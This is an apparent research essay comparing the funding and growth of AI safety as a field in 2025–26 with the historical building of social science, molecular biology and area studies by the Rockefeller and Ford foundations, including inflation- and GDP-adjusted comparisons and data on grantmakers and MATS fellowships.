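| Basic support for biology | $23.4 million |
| Specific branches of biology, such as genetics and physiology | $11.1 million |
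| Biology combined with chemistry | $10.7 million |
| Biology combined with physics | $3.3 million |
| Biology combined with mathematics | $0.5 million |

(The figure for chemistry is what remains after subtracting the others from the total.)

Nobody can read the cost of building molecular biology directly from these accounts. "Molecular biology" was only one of eight branches within the $11.1 million, alongside subjects such as ecology. The three combined categories, worth about $14.4 million, are closest to Weaver's idea of bringing the physical sciences into biology. The $48.9 million, however, leaves out the Foundation's separate and much larger spending on medicine and public health, some of which paid for closely related research. Weaver warned that the categories overlapped and that someone else sorting the same hundreds of grants would put many of them elsewhere. His dollar figures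 make experimental biology 55% of the programme, but his chart gives 52.9%.

The $48.9 million averages $1.8 million a year over 27 years. The whole science division started with about $2 million, so spending on experimental biology cannot have grown very fast. Experimental biology certainly had no year like 2026 for AI safety, when the main funder expected to triple its giving.

Across the whole programme, including agriculture and viruses, 62.5% of the money went directly to scientists' research and 13.5% to fellowships. Buildings and endowments together got less than 8%. The Rockefeller Archive Center notes that small, targeted grants also suited the Foundation during the Depression, when endowing whole institutions would have been hard to afford.

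#### People and organisations

By Weaver's count, about 1,400 people held fellowships or scholarships in the natural sciences and agriculture between 1932 and 1958, or 52 a year. Many were agricultural scientists, so far fewer entered molecular biology. Most of the 1,400 trained outside their own countries. Weaver thought a well-run fellowship programme was probably the safest and best use of a foundation's money, if it chose people carefully and then left them free to develop.

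Besides recruiting through fellowships, Weaver and his colleagues looked for scientists whose work already crossed disciplines and persuaded them to take up biological problems. The California Institute of Technology and the universities of Copenhagen and Uppsala received major grants. Weaver also paid for collaboration between physicists and biologists at Leeds, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later at King's College London. A chemist who joined this way might bring a laboratory and twenty years of experience. AI safety gets some similar recruits, such as the working professionals who join MATS.

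We can learn almost nothing about how fast molecular biology grew from its founding rate, because Weaver's grants mostly went to groups and departments inside existing universities. The field could grow for years without adding an organisation to a list like McAleese's.

The programme employed 36 officers over the 27 years, though not all at once. Another 78 scientists on the Foundation's own staff worked on agriculture and viruses. Weaver gave the officers and scientists much of the credit for the programme. He also spent a lot of his own time travelling to look for opportunities.

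#### Spending no faster than the people allowed

The Foundation was willing to start its agricultural work slowly while it looked for the right people. It sent specialists to Mexico in 1941 to see whether it could help farmers grow more food, and the Mexican government then invited it to collaborate. The programme cost $10,000 in its first year, $30,000 in its second, $20,000 in its third and nearly $200,000 in its fourth. It began with one Foundation scientist and one Mexican associate. By 1958 it had 18 Foundation staff and about 104 Mexican associates.

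In the 1950s Weaver devised a type of grant that reduced the pressure to spend. It lasted five or seven years and supported a leading scientist's research in general, without a detailed plan for the money. The scientist could draw up to about 50% more than the annual average in any one year, and kept whatever was left over. An internal memorandum of 1953 said this removed the "indecent temptation to spend money rather than lose it". The grant also let a scientist promise a young researcher next year's salary before another, shorter grant came through.

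By then governments had far more money for biology than the Foundation did. After the war the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and the Atomic Energy Commission all paid for biological research, and in about 1951 the Rockefeller Foundation began to cut its American grants. It made large final grants to around half a dozen groups that it had supported for some time. Weaver planned much of this withdrawal and urged the Foundation to turn to agriculture.

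He refused to say how much the money had achieved. He called every research grant "an experiment without a control", and the Foundation had often supplied only a small part of what a scientist needed. The effect of Ruml's programme is also uncertain, although the Memorial provided a large share of the money at places such as the London School of Economics, which makes its influence there easier to believe.

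### Area studies: wartime courses, then a boom

The first rapid expansion of area studies had to meet the urgent needs of the Second World War. On the eve of war in 1941, the American government had fewer than 20 specialists on the Soviet Union, including support staff, according to the National Council of Area Studies Associations' *Prospects for Faculty in Area Studies* (1991). The armed forces soon needed speakers of dozens of languages and people who could help govern occupied territory. The Army's courses on foreign areas and languages began in spring 1943, and by December more than 13,000 servicemen were taking them at 55 universities and colleges.

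The Army could move so fast partly because foundations had already paid for some of the groundwork. Few Americans studied Chinese or Japanese before the 1930s. With money from the Rockefeller Foundation, the American Council of Learned Societies, a federation of humanities associations, organised training in these languages and later in Russian, Turkish and Arabic. By the start of the war, about a dozen institutions were teaching at least one of these five languages with the foundation's support. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the programmes also developed short, intensive courses that were easy to adapt for soldiers. They also produced textbooks and dictionaries for languages such as Burmese and Tibetan.

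The courses were meant to produce useful servicemen quickly, and few of them became scholars. In 1944 the Rockefeller Foundation called a conference to discuss what universities should do in peacetime. Its officers met staff from the Carnegie Corporation, university scholars and people who had taught in the military programmes. Two years later the Social Science Research Council sent Robert Hall, one of the organisers of area studies, to see what universities had started. He found far more activity than he expected, though many programmes were still experiments or plans.

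Columbia University opened its Russian Institute in September 1946 with Rockefeller money. It started quickly because some of its staff came from an existing organisation. The historian Bruce Cumings writes in *Boundary Displacement* that the Soviet division of the Office of Strategic Services, America's wartime intelligence agency, moved to Columbia to form the basis of the institute. Carnegie gave Harvard $740,000 for a similar centre in 1947.

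Rockefeller spent over $8 million on area studies between 1946 and 1954, a little under $1 million a year. Its early grants paid for Slavic studies at Stanford, Near Eastern studies at Princeton and Far Eastern studies at the University of Washington, among others. Officers again tried to reorganise the strongest existing centres instead of creating new ones. The programme was modest compared with Ruml's and had many more subjects to cover.

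#### Did Ford give $270 million?

The Ford Foundation then spent much more, but the total is uncertain. Cumings estimates that it gave 34 universities $270 million for area and language studies from 1953 to 1966, about $19 million a year. Other writers often quote the $270 million figure.

Ford's best-known grants add up to about $59 million, less than a quarter of the total Cumings gives. The Philanthropy Roundtable lists $15 million in 1960 and $21 million in 1961. Time's *Look East* reports what appear to be the 1960 grants: $5.6 million to Harvard, $5.5 million to Columbia and $4 million to the University of California. *Columbia Obtains Slightly Smaller Grant from Ford*, Milbauer's article in Harvard's student newspaper, reports that Ford gave Harvard another $12.5 million and Columbia $10.9 million in January 1965. Ford also spent $35 million on fellowships over two and a half decades,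 but those supported individuals.

Many smaller grants could make up part of the difference. Ford was helping African studies programmes at universities in the early 1950s, for instance, before the large grants began. The New York Times' *Area Studies* (1977) also mentions more than a quarter of a billion dollars from private sources, though it may rely on the same original figure as Cumings. Better evidence comes from the National Council of Area Studies Associations, which reports that Ford's support for international and area studies fell by almost $45 million in a single year, 1967–68, at the end of the boom. If Ford could cut that much in one year, it could easily have given $270 million over the previous fourteen.

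However, that cut also covered international studies, as did some of the large grants. Most of Columbia's 1965 grant was for its School of International Affairs, which taught much besides the languages and cultures of particular regions. The $270 million is plausible for international studies broadly defined, but these grants don't confirm that figure for area studies alone, and it may be too high.

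Ford also made large single grants. In July 1967 The Harvard Crimson reported a grant of almost $2.5 million for Far Eastern studies, which would give Harvard's East Asian Research Center more than it had received from all sources in its first ten years. The centre planned to use the money mainly for research, and also to buy library materials and endow professorships.

#### The National Defense Education Act

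The federal government joined in after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. The following year Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, whose Title VI offered universities grants for teaching foreign languages and area studies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Language and International Studies*, the programme and foundation money helped establish area studies departments at many universities over the next decade.

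The government supported 19 centres in 1959 and 106 in 1967, according to The New York Times. The number grew by 24% a year, or about 11 centres annually. Federal spending grew by only 13% a year over the same period, from $6 million to $15.8 million. If all of this had gone to the centres, the average per centre would have fallen from about $316,000 to $149,000. By this measure, the number of organisations grew faster than the money, whereas the opposite has happened in AI safety since 2024.

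But some of the "new" centres were existing programmes that had just won a federal grant. Columbia's Russian Institute, for example, was thirteen years old in 1959. So the founding rate was lower than 11 a year, perhaps much lower.

Federal money probably mattered less than Ford's at first. If federal funding rose steadily between the two dates, it came to about $98 million over nine years. Ford would have given more than that even if its true total were only half of $270 million. Congress might have acted without any foundations, because Sputnik had made knowledge of the Soviet Union a matter of national security. But it would have had fewer established centres to support.

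#### How many programmes and people?

Counts of university programmes are hard to combine, because each writer counted something different:

| Year | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 114 | Programmes and projects on any region, mainly at 24 universities that Hall surveyed |
| 1951 | 5 | Integrated programmes on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe |
| 1959 | 19 | Federally supported centres for any region |
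| 1967 | 106 | Same |
| About 1970 | 58 | Centres for Soviet and East European studies |

The first and fourth rows count different things, so the slight fall between them over twenty years doesn't mean that area studies shrank. Hall's total included undergraduate courses of study and group research projects, and a federally supported centre was usually much larger than either.

Soviet and East European studies offer the most consistent comparison. Growth from five programmes in 1951 to 58 centres in about 1970 works out at 14% a year. Seven other universities already had significant programmes in 1951, and including them lowers the rate to 9%. Either way, the field added around two or three centres a year, fewer than the federal figures for all regions might suggest.

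In 1951 the country had 64 faculty members in Soviet and East European studies and 246 registered graduate students. By the end of the 1960s the field's main scholarly association had over 2,000 members, but that number includes students, librarians and government employees, so it can't be compared directly with the 1951 faculty count. The growth in teaching is clearer, as around 40,000 students were taking Russian classes at the start of the 1970s.

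African studies started later. Legters, who worked on the federal programme, wrote in *The National Defense Education Act and African Studies* that they were "still in their infancy" when the 1958 Act passed. The African Studies Association began in March 1957 with 48 founding fellows, its term for members who taught or did research on Africa. It had 178 fellows within a year and an estimated 1,400 members by 1969.

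That is growth of 32% a year from 1957, but only 21% a year from 1958, because so many scholars joined in the first year. Most of them must have been studying Africa already, since they can't all have become experts in twelve months. Even 21% is probably too high, because the 1958 figure leaves out associates, members with a general interest in Africa whom the association did not count separately in its records.

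The study of African languages grew faster still, from seven students in 1958 to 2,083 in colleges and universities in 1970. The growth rate, 61% a year, is high mainly because the starting number was so small.

New PhDs were not the only researchers to join African studies in the 1960s. Philip Curtin, president of the African Studies Association in 1970, noted that American professors in other subjects took up research on Africa, and that scholars moved to American universities from Europe and Africa. The field was also older than the foundations' role in it might suggest. Howard, a historically Black university, had started an African studies programme in 1923, and scholars such as W. E. B. Du Bois had published on Africa for decades.

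### The fear of superficial work

Rockefeller's officers worried from the start that area studies would teach students a little about everything in a region without training them properly in anything. Many academics shared this worry, and some departments disliked the competition. Joseph Willits, who directed the Foundation's social science division, wrote in July 1944 that teaching without research would drift towards "spot information and travelogue reporting". He thought this could interest beginners but would never help Americans understand other cultures as well as they understood their own.

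To fix this, he insisted on research. The officers also looked for scholars who were expert in both a region and a discipline, such as economics or history. Few people were expert in both at the time, so this standard must have limited how quickly the Foundation could make good grants. It may partly explain why Rockefeller spent so little each year.

Scholars adopted similar safeguards themselves. In 1958 Melville Herskovits, the African Studies Association's first president, told its members to take their degrees in established disciplines, which he called "our best insurance against the vagaries of academic faddism". According to the National Council of Area Studies Associations, nearly all doctorates in the field continued to be in disciplines such as history or political science, and even the largest African studies centres had few permanent teaching posts of their own.

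By the 1980s, some of the field's weaknesses were nearly the opposite of what Willits had feared. Lambert, Barber and colleagues (1984) assessed the field for the Defense Department in *Beyond Growth*. They visited 20 universities, met about 300 faculty members and 150 students, and analysed the training of 344 applicants for dissertation fellowships. They found that a typical student took most courses in their own discipline and too few that dealt directly with the region, and that too many specialists spoke the region's languages poorly.

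Lambert and colleagues give several reasons for this besides the rule that area specialists should belong to a discipline. Fellowships were too short for students to learn a difficult language and do research abroad. Scholars chose their own topics, and government agencies paid for research that suited their narrow missions, so "largely undirected growth" left some regions and subjects neglected. Few students learned the rarest languages, and universities under financial pressure were tempted to stop teaching them.

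The same assessment called American area studies an immensely valuable resource, unrivalled in the world. The Association of American Universities ran the study and was asking for more money, much of which had previously gone to its members, so the praise is somewhat less credible. The criticisms are more convincing, although they too supported requests for funding. They suggest that fast growth had produced many real scholars but too few with particular skills, which is a milder failure than a field full of travelogues.

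### What happened when Ford withdrew

Congress passed an International Education Act in 1966, and Ford expected the government to take over more of the cost of area studies. The foundation also had financial troubles, so it cut its support sharply in 1967–68. But Congress never provided money for the Act. The *Washington Liaison Committee Report* shows that Congress also froze existing funds for language training and area programmes at $15.7 million for the 1968 budget year. Federal spending on outside research in foreign affairs fell by half between 1967 and 1970.

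Graduate schools could not slow down as quickly. Students who had started during the boom kept finishing their doctorates in the 1970s, just as universities were cutting programmes and leaving posts unfilled. In Soviet and East European studies, the number of new PhDs each year fell by about half between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Russian classes had fewer than 24,000 students by the beginning of the 1980s.

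African studies also had a political crisis. Arguments over race and the Vietnam War disrupted the association's 1969 meeting in Montreal, and some members left for good. Membership was back to 1,400 by 1972 but stayed between 1,400 and 1,600 until the late 1980s. The dispute may have contributed to this slow growth, but universities were also hiring fewer specialists.

Ruml's and Weaver's programmes ended more gently than Ford's. The Rockefeller Foundation took over Ruml's programme from the Memorial, and by the time Weaver cut American biology grants, several government agencies were already paying for the same research. Ford withdrew because it expected money that Congress had authorised but not appropriated.

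### Was it a decades-long build-up?

The phrase fits molecular biology best. Over the 27 years Weaver's accounts cover, the Foundation gave fairly small sums to a few kinds of biology, often to scientists whose training other people had paid for. Its officers also inherited contacts from a decade of earlier Rockefeller grants to European and American science.

How fast social science was built depends on whether one counts only the Memorial's initial spending or also the support that followed. The Memorial spent most of its money within seven years, but the Rockefeller Foundation kept many of its projects going. By 1951 the two had given the Social Science Research Council $10 million, with $2.7 million coming from the Memorial and the rest from the Foundation. The Memorial also gave steady support for ten years to the National Bureau of Economic Research, which did pioneering work on business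 cycles and national income, and the Foundation gave it larger sums afterwards. The Rockefeller Archive Center thinks the Bureau owed much of its early success and survival to the Memorial.

In area studies, each patron had its own timetable. The Rockefeller Foundation describes its work as a 12-year programme, while the National Academies treat 1958 to 1972 as the foundational period of the federal programmes. The whole effort took more than thirty years, from the first language grants of the 1930s to Ford's withdrawal, and growth was very uneven. The Army's courses expanded enormously within nine months in 1943, and a second boom, after Sputnik, lasted about ten years. Between the two booms, Soviet studies had only five integrated programmes and 64 teachers.

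Each fast period therefore followed a slower one. Ruml had universities to expand, the Army had textbooks and intensive courses, and the centres of the 1960s had scholars who had learned their languages during the war. AI safety had very little to build on in 2015, but much more by the end of 2024. The spending of 2025 and 2026 is probably best compared with one of these fast periods, and the years from 2015 to 2024 with the slower preparation before it.

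## The four fields on the same scales

Comparing Ruml's seven years with AI safety's last two requires converting 1920s dollars into today's dollars, and two common methods give opposite rankings. AI safety's largest funder gave nearly seven times as much in 2025 as the Memorial gave in an average year if we adjust for consumer prices, but little more than a third as much if we measure giving as a share of the American economy.

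### Converting the Memorial's money

The Memorial spent at least $20 million on social science in seven years, or $2.86 million a year, and 1925 is about the middle of the period. The Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-*, a table of official American price data, has an index of 17.5 for 1925 and 321.9 for 2025. The conversion by prices is therefore:

$2.86 million × 321.9 / 17.5 ≈ $53 million

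To convert by share of the economy, one divides by the size of the economy at the time and multiplies by its size now. For 1925 the best match is gross national product, which counts what Americans earn abroad and was within 1% of GDP in 1929. It was $88.5 billion, according to FRED's *Gross National Product in Current Prices for United States*, a scholarly series that ends in 1955. The official series, FRED's *Gross National Product*, gives $30.8 trillion for 2025:

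$2.86 million × $30,800 billion / $88.5 billion ≈ $995 million

The older series runs slightly low. In 1929, the first year both cover, it is $101.5 billion and the official one is $105.3 billion. Raising the 1925 figure in the same proportion cuts the result to about $960 million. This result is still approximate, because nobody collected GDP data before the 1930s. Williamson's *Sources and Techniques Used in the Construction of Annual GDP, 1790-1928* explains that estimates for earlier years rely on sources compiled for other purposes.

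The second answer is 18 times the first because the American economy has grown about 18-fold since 1925, after inflation.

### The comparison table

For Weaver's programme, the choice of year matters far more. The economy was eight times as large in 1958 as in 1932, measured in dollars of the time. His $1.8 million a year comes to about $750 million by share of GDP when converted from 1935, but only $116 million when converted from 1958. The figure in the table is the average of separate conversions for each year, assuming he spent the same amount every year. The figures for both patrons of area studies were calculated the same way, using official data from DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)*.

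| Field | Patron and years | Per year, at the time | In 2025 prices | At the same share of GDP in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social science | Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial, 1922–28 | $2.9 million | $53 million | $960 million |
| Molecular biology | Rockefeller Foundation, 1932–58 | $1.8 million | $32 million | $380 million |
| Area studies | Rockefeller Foundation, 1946–54 | $0.9 million | $12 million | $91 million |
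| Area studies | Ford Foundation, 1953–66 | $19.3 million | $213 million | $1.1 billion |
| AI safety | All main donors, 2015–25 | $90 million | $95 million | $100 million |
| AI safety | Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million | $351 million | $351 million |
| AI safety | Coefficient Giving, 2026 (expected) | Over $1 billion | Over $950 million | Over $950 million |

The Ford row relies on the doubtful total of $270 million. If the true total was half that, Ford's yearly giving would have been about $107 million in today's prices and $570 million by share of GDP. The molecular biology row overstates giving to the field because it includes all of experimental biology. The grants that combined biology with chemistry, physics or mathematics come to only about $9 million a year in today's prices and $110 million by share of GDP.

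The row for all AI safety donors is also rough. It adds up the yearly estimates since 2015, with steady growth assumed for years without an estimate, and for 2024 it includes only Coefficient Giving. It leaves out the cryptocurrency gift that the Future of Life Institute has barely spent.

For 2026, the price conversion uses the October index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). The GDP conversion uses the average of the first three quarters, about $32.5 trillion, from Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*.

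Adjusted for inflation, AI safety was already the largest of the four fields in 2025. As a share of GDP, it caught up with the Memorial only in 2026. Scaled by GDP, its main donors gave about $1.1 billion in total from 2015 to 2025, not much more than the Memorial spent on social science in an average year. Even if the true total were twice this estimate, AI safety's yearly average would be only about a fifth of the Memorial's.

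The 2026 figure covers a single year, however, while the earlier ones are averages over at least seven years. Coefficient Giving made most of its grants above $20 million against global catastrophic risks in 2026. Its average for 2024 to 2026 is about $490 million on either scale, roughly half the Memorial's average by share of GDP. Ford also had exceptional years. Its best-known grants of 1961 totaled $21 million, which is about $226 million in today's prices and $1.15 billion by share of GDP. Those grants alone were a slightly larger share of the economy than Coefficient Giving's expected total for 2026.

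### Which scale answers which question

MeasuringWorth's *Choosing the Best Indicator to Measure Relative Worth*, a guide from a website run by economic historians, recommends different scales for different questions. A price or wage index shows what a project would cost to repeat. Share of GDP shows how important the project was in its day, because a poorer country had less labour and material for all its projects. The Empire State Building cost $41 million in 1931, which was about $491 million in 2009 prices. The same share of the economy in 2009 was $7.6 billion.

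Neither scale shows how many people a patron could hire, which matters most for building a field. Salaries have risen faster than prices but more slowly than the whole economy. Williamson and Cain's *Defining Measures of Worth* gives the example of an accountant who earned $2,250 in 1931, or about $40,000 in 2021 prices. The median accountant in 2021 earned $77,250.

On those figures, the Memorial's yearly budget would have paid about 1,270 accountants in 1931. Coefficient Giving's 2025 budget would pay about 4,500 at the 2021 salary, and somewhat fewer at today's. Measured in accountants' salaries, AI safety's largest funder therefore had between three and four times the Memorial's budget. This is probably the most useful of the three comparisons for judging how many people each funder could bring into its field, although AI researchers are paid far more than accountants.

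Share of GDP is the better measure for judging whether American philanthropy has made an effort like this before, and by that measure it has done so at least twice. But share of GDP is a poor guide to how much money a field can use, because an economy 18 times larger doesn't produce 18 times as many good ideas about how to make AI safe, or 18 times as many people able to supervise a beginner.

### Growth in people and organisations

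Only AI safety has counts of both people and organisations for its first ten years. For the other fields, the nearest available figures cover different periods or only part of the field:

| Field | People | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Social science | No count | About 12 new ones in the Memorial's seven years |
| Molecular biology | No count | No count |
| Area studies | African studies: from 178 fellows in 1958 to about 1,400 members in 1969, or 21% a year | Soviet and East European studies: from 5 programmes in 1951 to 58 centres in about 1970, or 14% a year |
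| AI safety, 2015–25 | Technical staff: from 30–50 to about 600, or 28–35% a year | Technical groups: from 5 to 66, or about 30% a year |

AI safety grew faster than the parts of area studies with usable counts, but the comparison favors AI safety. There were only five technical groups in the starting year, and measuring from a year later, when there were ten, lowers their growth rate to about 23% a year. The 2025 staff count was also more thorough than the 2015 estimate, so some of the apparent growth in staff probably isn't real.

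In absolute numbers, the growth of African studies and AI safety looks more alike. The African Studies Association gained about 1,200 members in eleven years. AI safety gained at most 1,100 full-time equivalents in ten, or perhaps twice that if McAleese missed as many people as readers suspected. The Association's figure overstates the number of working researchers because its members include students and part-timers. Still, African studies was only one of several regional fields. Soviet and East European studies had 310 faculty and graduate students in 1951, and its main association had over 2,000 members by the end of the 1960s, which is growth of about 11% a year.

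AI safety stands out most for the number of organisations founded. Counting groups on both of McAleese's lists only once, just under 100 started between 2016 and September 2025, or about ten a year. The Memorial helped to start fewer than two a year. But those were mostly university centres, while many AI safety groups are tiny, so the difference in growth is smaller than the founding rates suggest.

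Growth in funding is harder to compare, because there are no consistent yearly figures for any earlier patron. Donations to AI safety grew by 52% a year from 2019 to 2025. Federal spending on area studies centres grew by 13% a year in the 1960s, and Weaver's budget was nearly flat. Ruml must have increased the Memorial's social science grants very quickly in 1923, since it had made hardly any before him, but the rate can't be calculated from seven-year totals.

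### What the patrons' dollars had to pay for

Earlier patrons mostly added to posts that universities already paid for. Kohler reports in *A Policy for the Advancement of Science*, a history of Rockefeller science funding in the 1920s, that eight private universities had endowments of $20 million to $69 million in the middle of the decade. Chicago's $54 million would have produced $2.7 million a year at the 5% return that Kohler's other figures imply, while the Memorial's grants to the university averaged less than $500,000. Raymond Fosdick wrote in 1927 that the Rockefeller charities' money had become too small to affect the quantity of higher education and could only improve its quality.

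Universities were also growing quickly without the foundations' help. They awarded 615 PhDs across all subjects in 1920 and 3,290 in 1940, an increase of almost 9% a year. A discipline that kept pace would have more than doubled its yearly number of PhDs in ten years. Some of the Memorial's apparent success must have been this general expansion, and the universities paid for most of it.

AI safety's donors often have to pay all of an organization's costs, including rent and the director's salary. Comparing their total spending with the Memorial's therefore overstates the relative amount of research they support. The effect is weaker where AI safety researchers work inside universities, companies or governments.

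Computing and competition with AI companies push costs up further. In 2025, donors committed at least $500,000 for every person on McAleese's lists who did not work for a government. At that rate, the Memorial's $53 million a year would support only about 100 people in AI safety. The $500,000 somewhat overstates the yearly cost, because some commitments cover several years, but consumer prices are still a poor measure of what this kind of research costs.

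High pay for scarce people predates AI safety. According to Kohler, the Rockefeller charities had to pay the economist Edmund Day $18,000 a year to recruit him in the late 1920s. That is about $330,000 in today's prices, and eight times the pay Williamson and Cain give for an accountant. But Day was a senior official, and few of the scholars he funded would have had such offers. AI companies, by contrast, also want to hire the researchers themselves.

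Dividing each field's spending by American GDP distorts the comparison less than one might expect. AI safety's donors and researchers work in several countries, so a share of world GDP would suit the field better. But the fund backed by the Estonian Jaan Tallinn and the Swiss foundation Macroscopic gave only about 13% of the six main funders' total in 2025, so removing the foreign donors would hardly change the ranking. The Memorial also spent money abroad, including $1.25 million in London. The Depression causes a larger distortion because American GDP fell by nearly half between 1929 and 1933. An unchanged budget in those years would have almost doubled as a share of GDP without paying for twice as much biology.

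A single funder's total also leaves out much of a field's money. For area studies, federal grants in the 1960s add roughly $110 million a year in today's prices, or $500 million by share of GDP. By that second measure, the grants and Ford's giving together come to about $1.6 billion a year. If AI safety's other donors give as much as expected in 2026, the comparable total will be about $1.7 billion. On this scale, AI safety is only now reaching the level of area studies in its boom years, when the money had to cover most of the world's regions and languages.

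### What follows for the three positions

The comparison supports Berger's admission that his organisation had been too slow. Until 2025, AI safety received a far smaller share of the economy than social science did in the 1920s or area studies did in the 1960s, and neither of those fields faced a comparable deadline. But supporters of rapid growth can no longer cite the field's small size in the same way, because a donor who gives to AI safety in 2027 will be adding to one of the larger efforts of its kind, even on the scale that makes it look smallest.

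For critics of fast growth, AI safety's funding is more worrying than its headcount. If nobody left, about 32% of people in a field growing at 21% a year, as African studies did in the 1960s, would have less than two years' experience. At AI safety's growth rate of 28% to 35% a year, the share would be 39% to 45%. That would make it harder to find a mentor, but the difference is one of degree. The earlier fields' records, however, show no main patron doubling its giving in one year and roughly tripling it in the next. The critics' concerns therefore apply more to the hiring that will follow the 2026 grants than to the growth McAleese has already counted.

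People who think there is no time to build a field can point to Soviet studies. Five years after Columbia opened its Russian Institute, the United States still had only 64 faculty members in the field. The field's main foundation patron was then giving about $12 million a year in today's prices to all of area studies, so a richer patron might have achieved more in the same time. AI safety now has a richer patron, along with hundreds of experienced people whom it lacked in 2015. We can't tell from any of the money scales whether that is enough to make newcomers useful within a few years.

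## How much money and how many people a young field can take in each year

Absorptive capacity is how much extra money and how many newcomers a field can take in per year before the quality of the work falls. Oehlsen thinks AI safety has plenty of capacity left, whereas critics of fast growth fear that newcomers already outnumber the people able to teach them. Nobody has measured the limit directly. The closest evidence comes from one funder's expansion, training programmes, and two occasions when research money rose quickly and then stopped.

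### Tripling one team's grants

Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made $40 million of grants in 2024 and expected to make more than $140 million in 2025. Mendel (2025) reported in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that the team had tripled its headcount in the same year. He and his colleagues thought that their best grants and the ones they had nearly refused were each still doing about as much good per dollar as before. If they are right, the field was far from the limit of how much money it could use well.

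Mendel also explains how this could happen. A new grantmaker can encourage people to propose more ambitious projects, as well as review more of the existing applications. When the researcher Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing, Mendel urged him to think bigger, and their conversations led to a $1 million grant to Gross and Rajashree Agrawal. The two later founded Theorem, a startup that works on proving mathematically that software does what it should. One of Mendel's colleagues added that without him the team would have made fewer and worse grants in the areas he knew best.

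But the team was judging its own grants in a post meant to recruit more grantmakers, and some of the grants were only months old. Mendel gives no scores that an outsider could check. Theorem soon raised money at a high valuation, which reflects investors' opinion of the company but is very weak evidence of whether it makes AI safer.

A Coefficient Giving grantmaker writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that opportunities in technical safety look significantly better than they did in 2021. If they were still improving in 2025, the improvement could have hidden a drop in quality caused by faster spending. Berger also thought the 2024 rate was too slow, so good projects were probably waiting for money. Either advantage could be missing in a second tripling.

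One critic who replied to Mendel had spoken to the funder three times. He thought the funder was able to support work on the hardest parts of alignment but mostly didn't, because few of its grantmakers understood those problems well enough. A team with so few such grantmakers could triple its grants, see no decline in their quality by its own standards, and still miss the most important work.

### A few dozen grantmakers

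In early 2026, the equivalent of perhaps 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. This is a quick, low-confidence estimate that leaves out programme leaders and advisers. Donors gave about $490 million in 2025, or $8 million to $16 million per grantmaker. If they give $1.78 billion in 2026 and the number of grantmakers stays the same, the amount per grantmaker will rise to between $30 million and $60 million.

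Mendel's team had three grant investigators in late 2025, so each handled about $47 million that year. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* predicted that a new recruit in 2026 would move more than $30 million in the first year and might well move more than $100 million. Muehlhauser wrote that without that recruit, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. In September, Coefficient Giving still named staff time as its main constraint.

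Hiring has been slow. When Mendel got his offer, the team had no other candidate left. He expected the team to lower its standards slightly in the next round, but feared lasting harm if it lowered them a lot. Muehlhauser had to extend a deadline in May 2026 because too few people had applied. He hires some people straight from university, and four of them moved large sums within 18 months. But a funder, like a research group, can run short of supervisors, and he can take on only so many of these hires before he needs more experienced managers.

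Scott Alexander doubted that grantmaking needs to be so slow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people, sometimes including him, for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the Fund should stop if it doesn't. Muehlhauser replied that he knew discouraging facts about some of the Fund's grantees, and that his new staff would mostly be planning and creating projects, not answering applications. Both could be right, since quick grants may do a lot of good and still do less per dollar than slow ones. A funder that can't investigate enough grants to spend all its money should probably make some of each.

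Coefficient Giving has also worked around the shortage of grantmakers by making bigger grants. Its commitments to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI come to about $300 million, or nearly a third of what it expects to give for AI safety in 2026. Making three large grants takes far fewer grantmakers than making 300 small ones. But the recipients must then find and supervise the people, and their capacity to do so may limit the field's growth instead.

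### Applicants, places and mentors

AI safety has no shortage of people who want to join. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers for the summer 2026 programme, an acceptance rate of 5.7%. Four cohorts earlier, MATS received 1,184 completed applications, according to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, so the number grew by about 37% a year over two years. The growth wasn't steady, as one cohort in between drew only 878 applications.

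MATS could have grown by about half while still accepting only applicants whom a mentor had ranked. A language model screened the applications first, and scores based on research and technical skill then cut the number to 804. Mentors reviewed those and ranked 189 as people they might supervise. Of these, 126 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list. To double, MATS would have needed more mentors or mentors willing to rank more people.

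More mentors may be available. For winter 2024–25, MATS expected to have 80 places for fellows, but 87 would-be mentors together wanted 223. Some of the 87 were presumably unsuitable, but the programme evidently had room to expand. Its Summer 2026 programme was its largest so far, with about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Having almost as many mentors as fellows takes a lot of senior people's time, though each mentor gives only part of the week for a few months.

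SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) is part-time and remote, so it requires less of everyone involved. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. In the previous round, it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. The keenest applicants may also have been the best, so applying to more projects probably explains only part of the difference.

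#### Has the quality of fellows fallen?

The average rating MATS mentors gave their fellows changed little over the four cohorts before summer 2026. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives the averages, in order, as 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10. The share of fellows rated 8 or higher rose from 22% to 40%, with a dip in between.

The stable ratings can't show what happens when MATS grows, because the programme hardly grew over that period. The numbers of fellows with ratings were 95, 76, 106 and 93. Mentors also rate fellows they chose themselves, and may compare each one with others in the same group. The summer 2026 cohort was larger and would be a better test, but it had no ratings when MATS did the analysis in May.

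More applicants won't necessarily mean better fellows either. In the overview of the same analysis (MATS, 2026), information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in, but not how mentors rated them afterwards. The overall quality of the applicants probably matters more than how carefully MATS chooses among them.

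#### Jobs afterwards

Most MATS fellows find work in the field. In spring 2026 MATS had 527 alumni and said that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. It later put the figure at 75% for everyone who graduated before 2026. The 2025 graduates may have found it harder to get jobs, or just had less time to look. These figures don't measure how many fellows would have found such work without MATS, and since it turns away nearly 95% of applicants, many of them would have had good prospects anyway. A 2025 alumni survey adds little, because MATS got only 123 replies and warns that successful people were more likely to answer.

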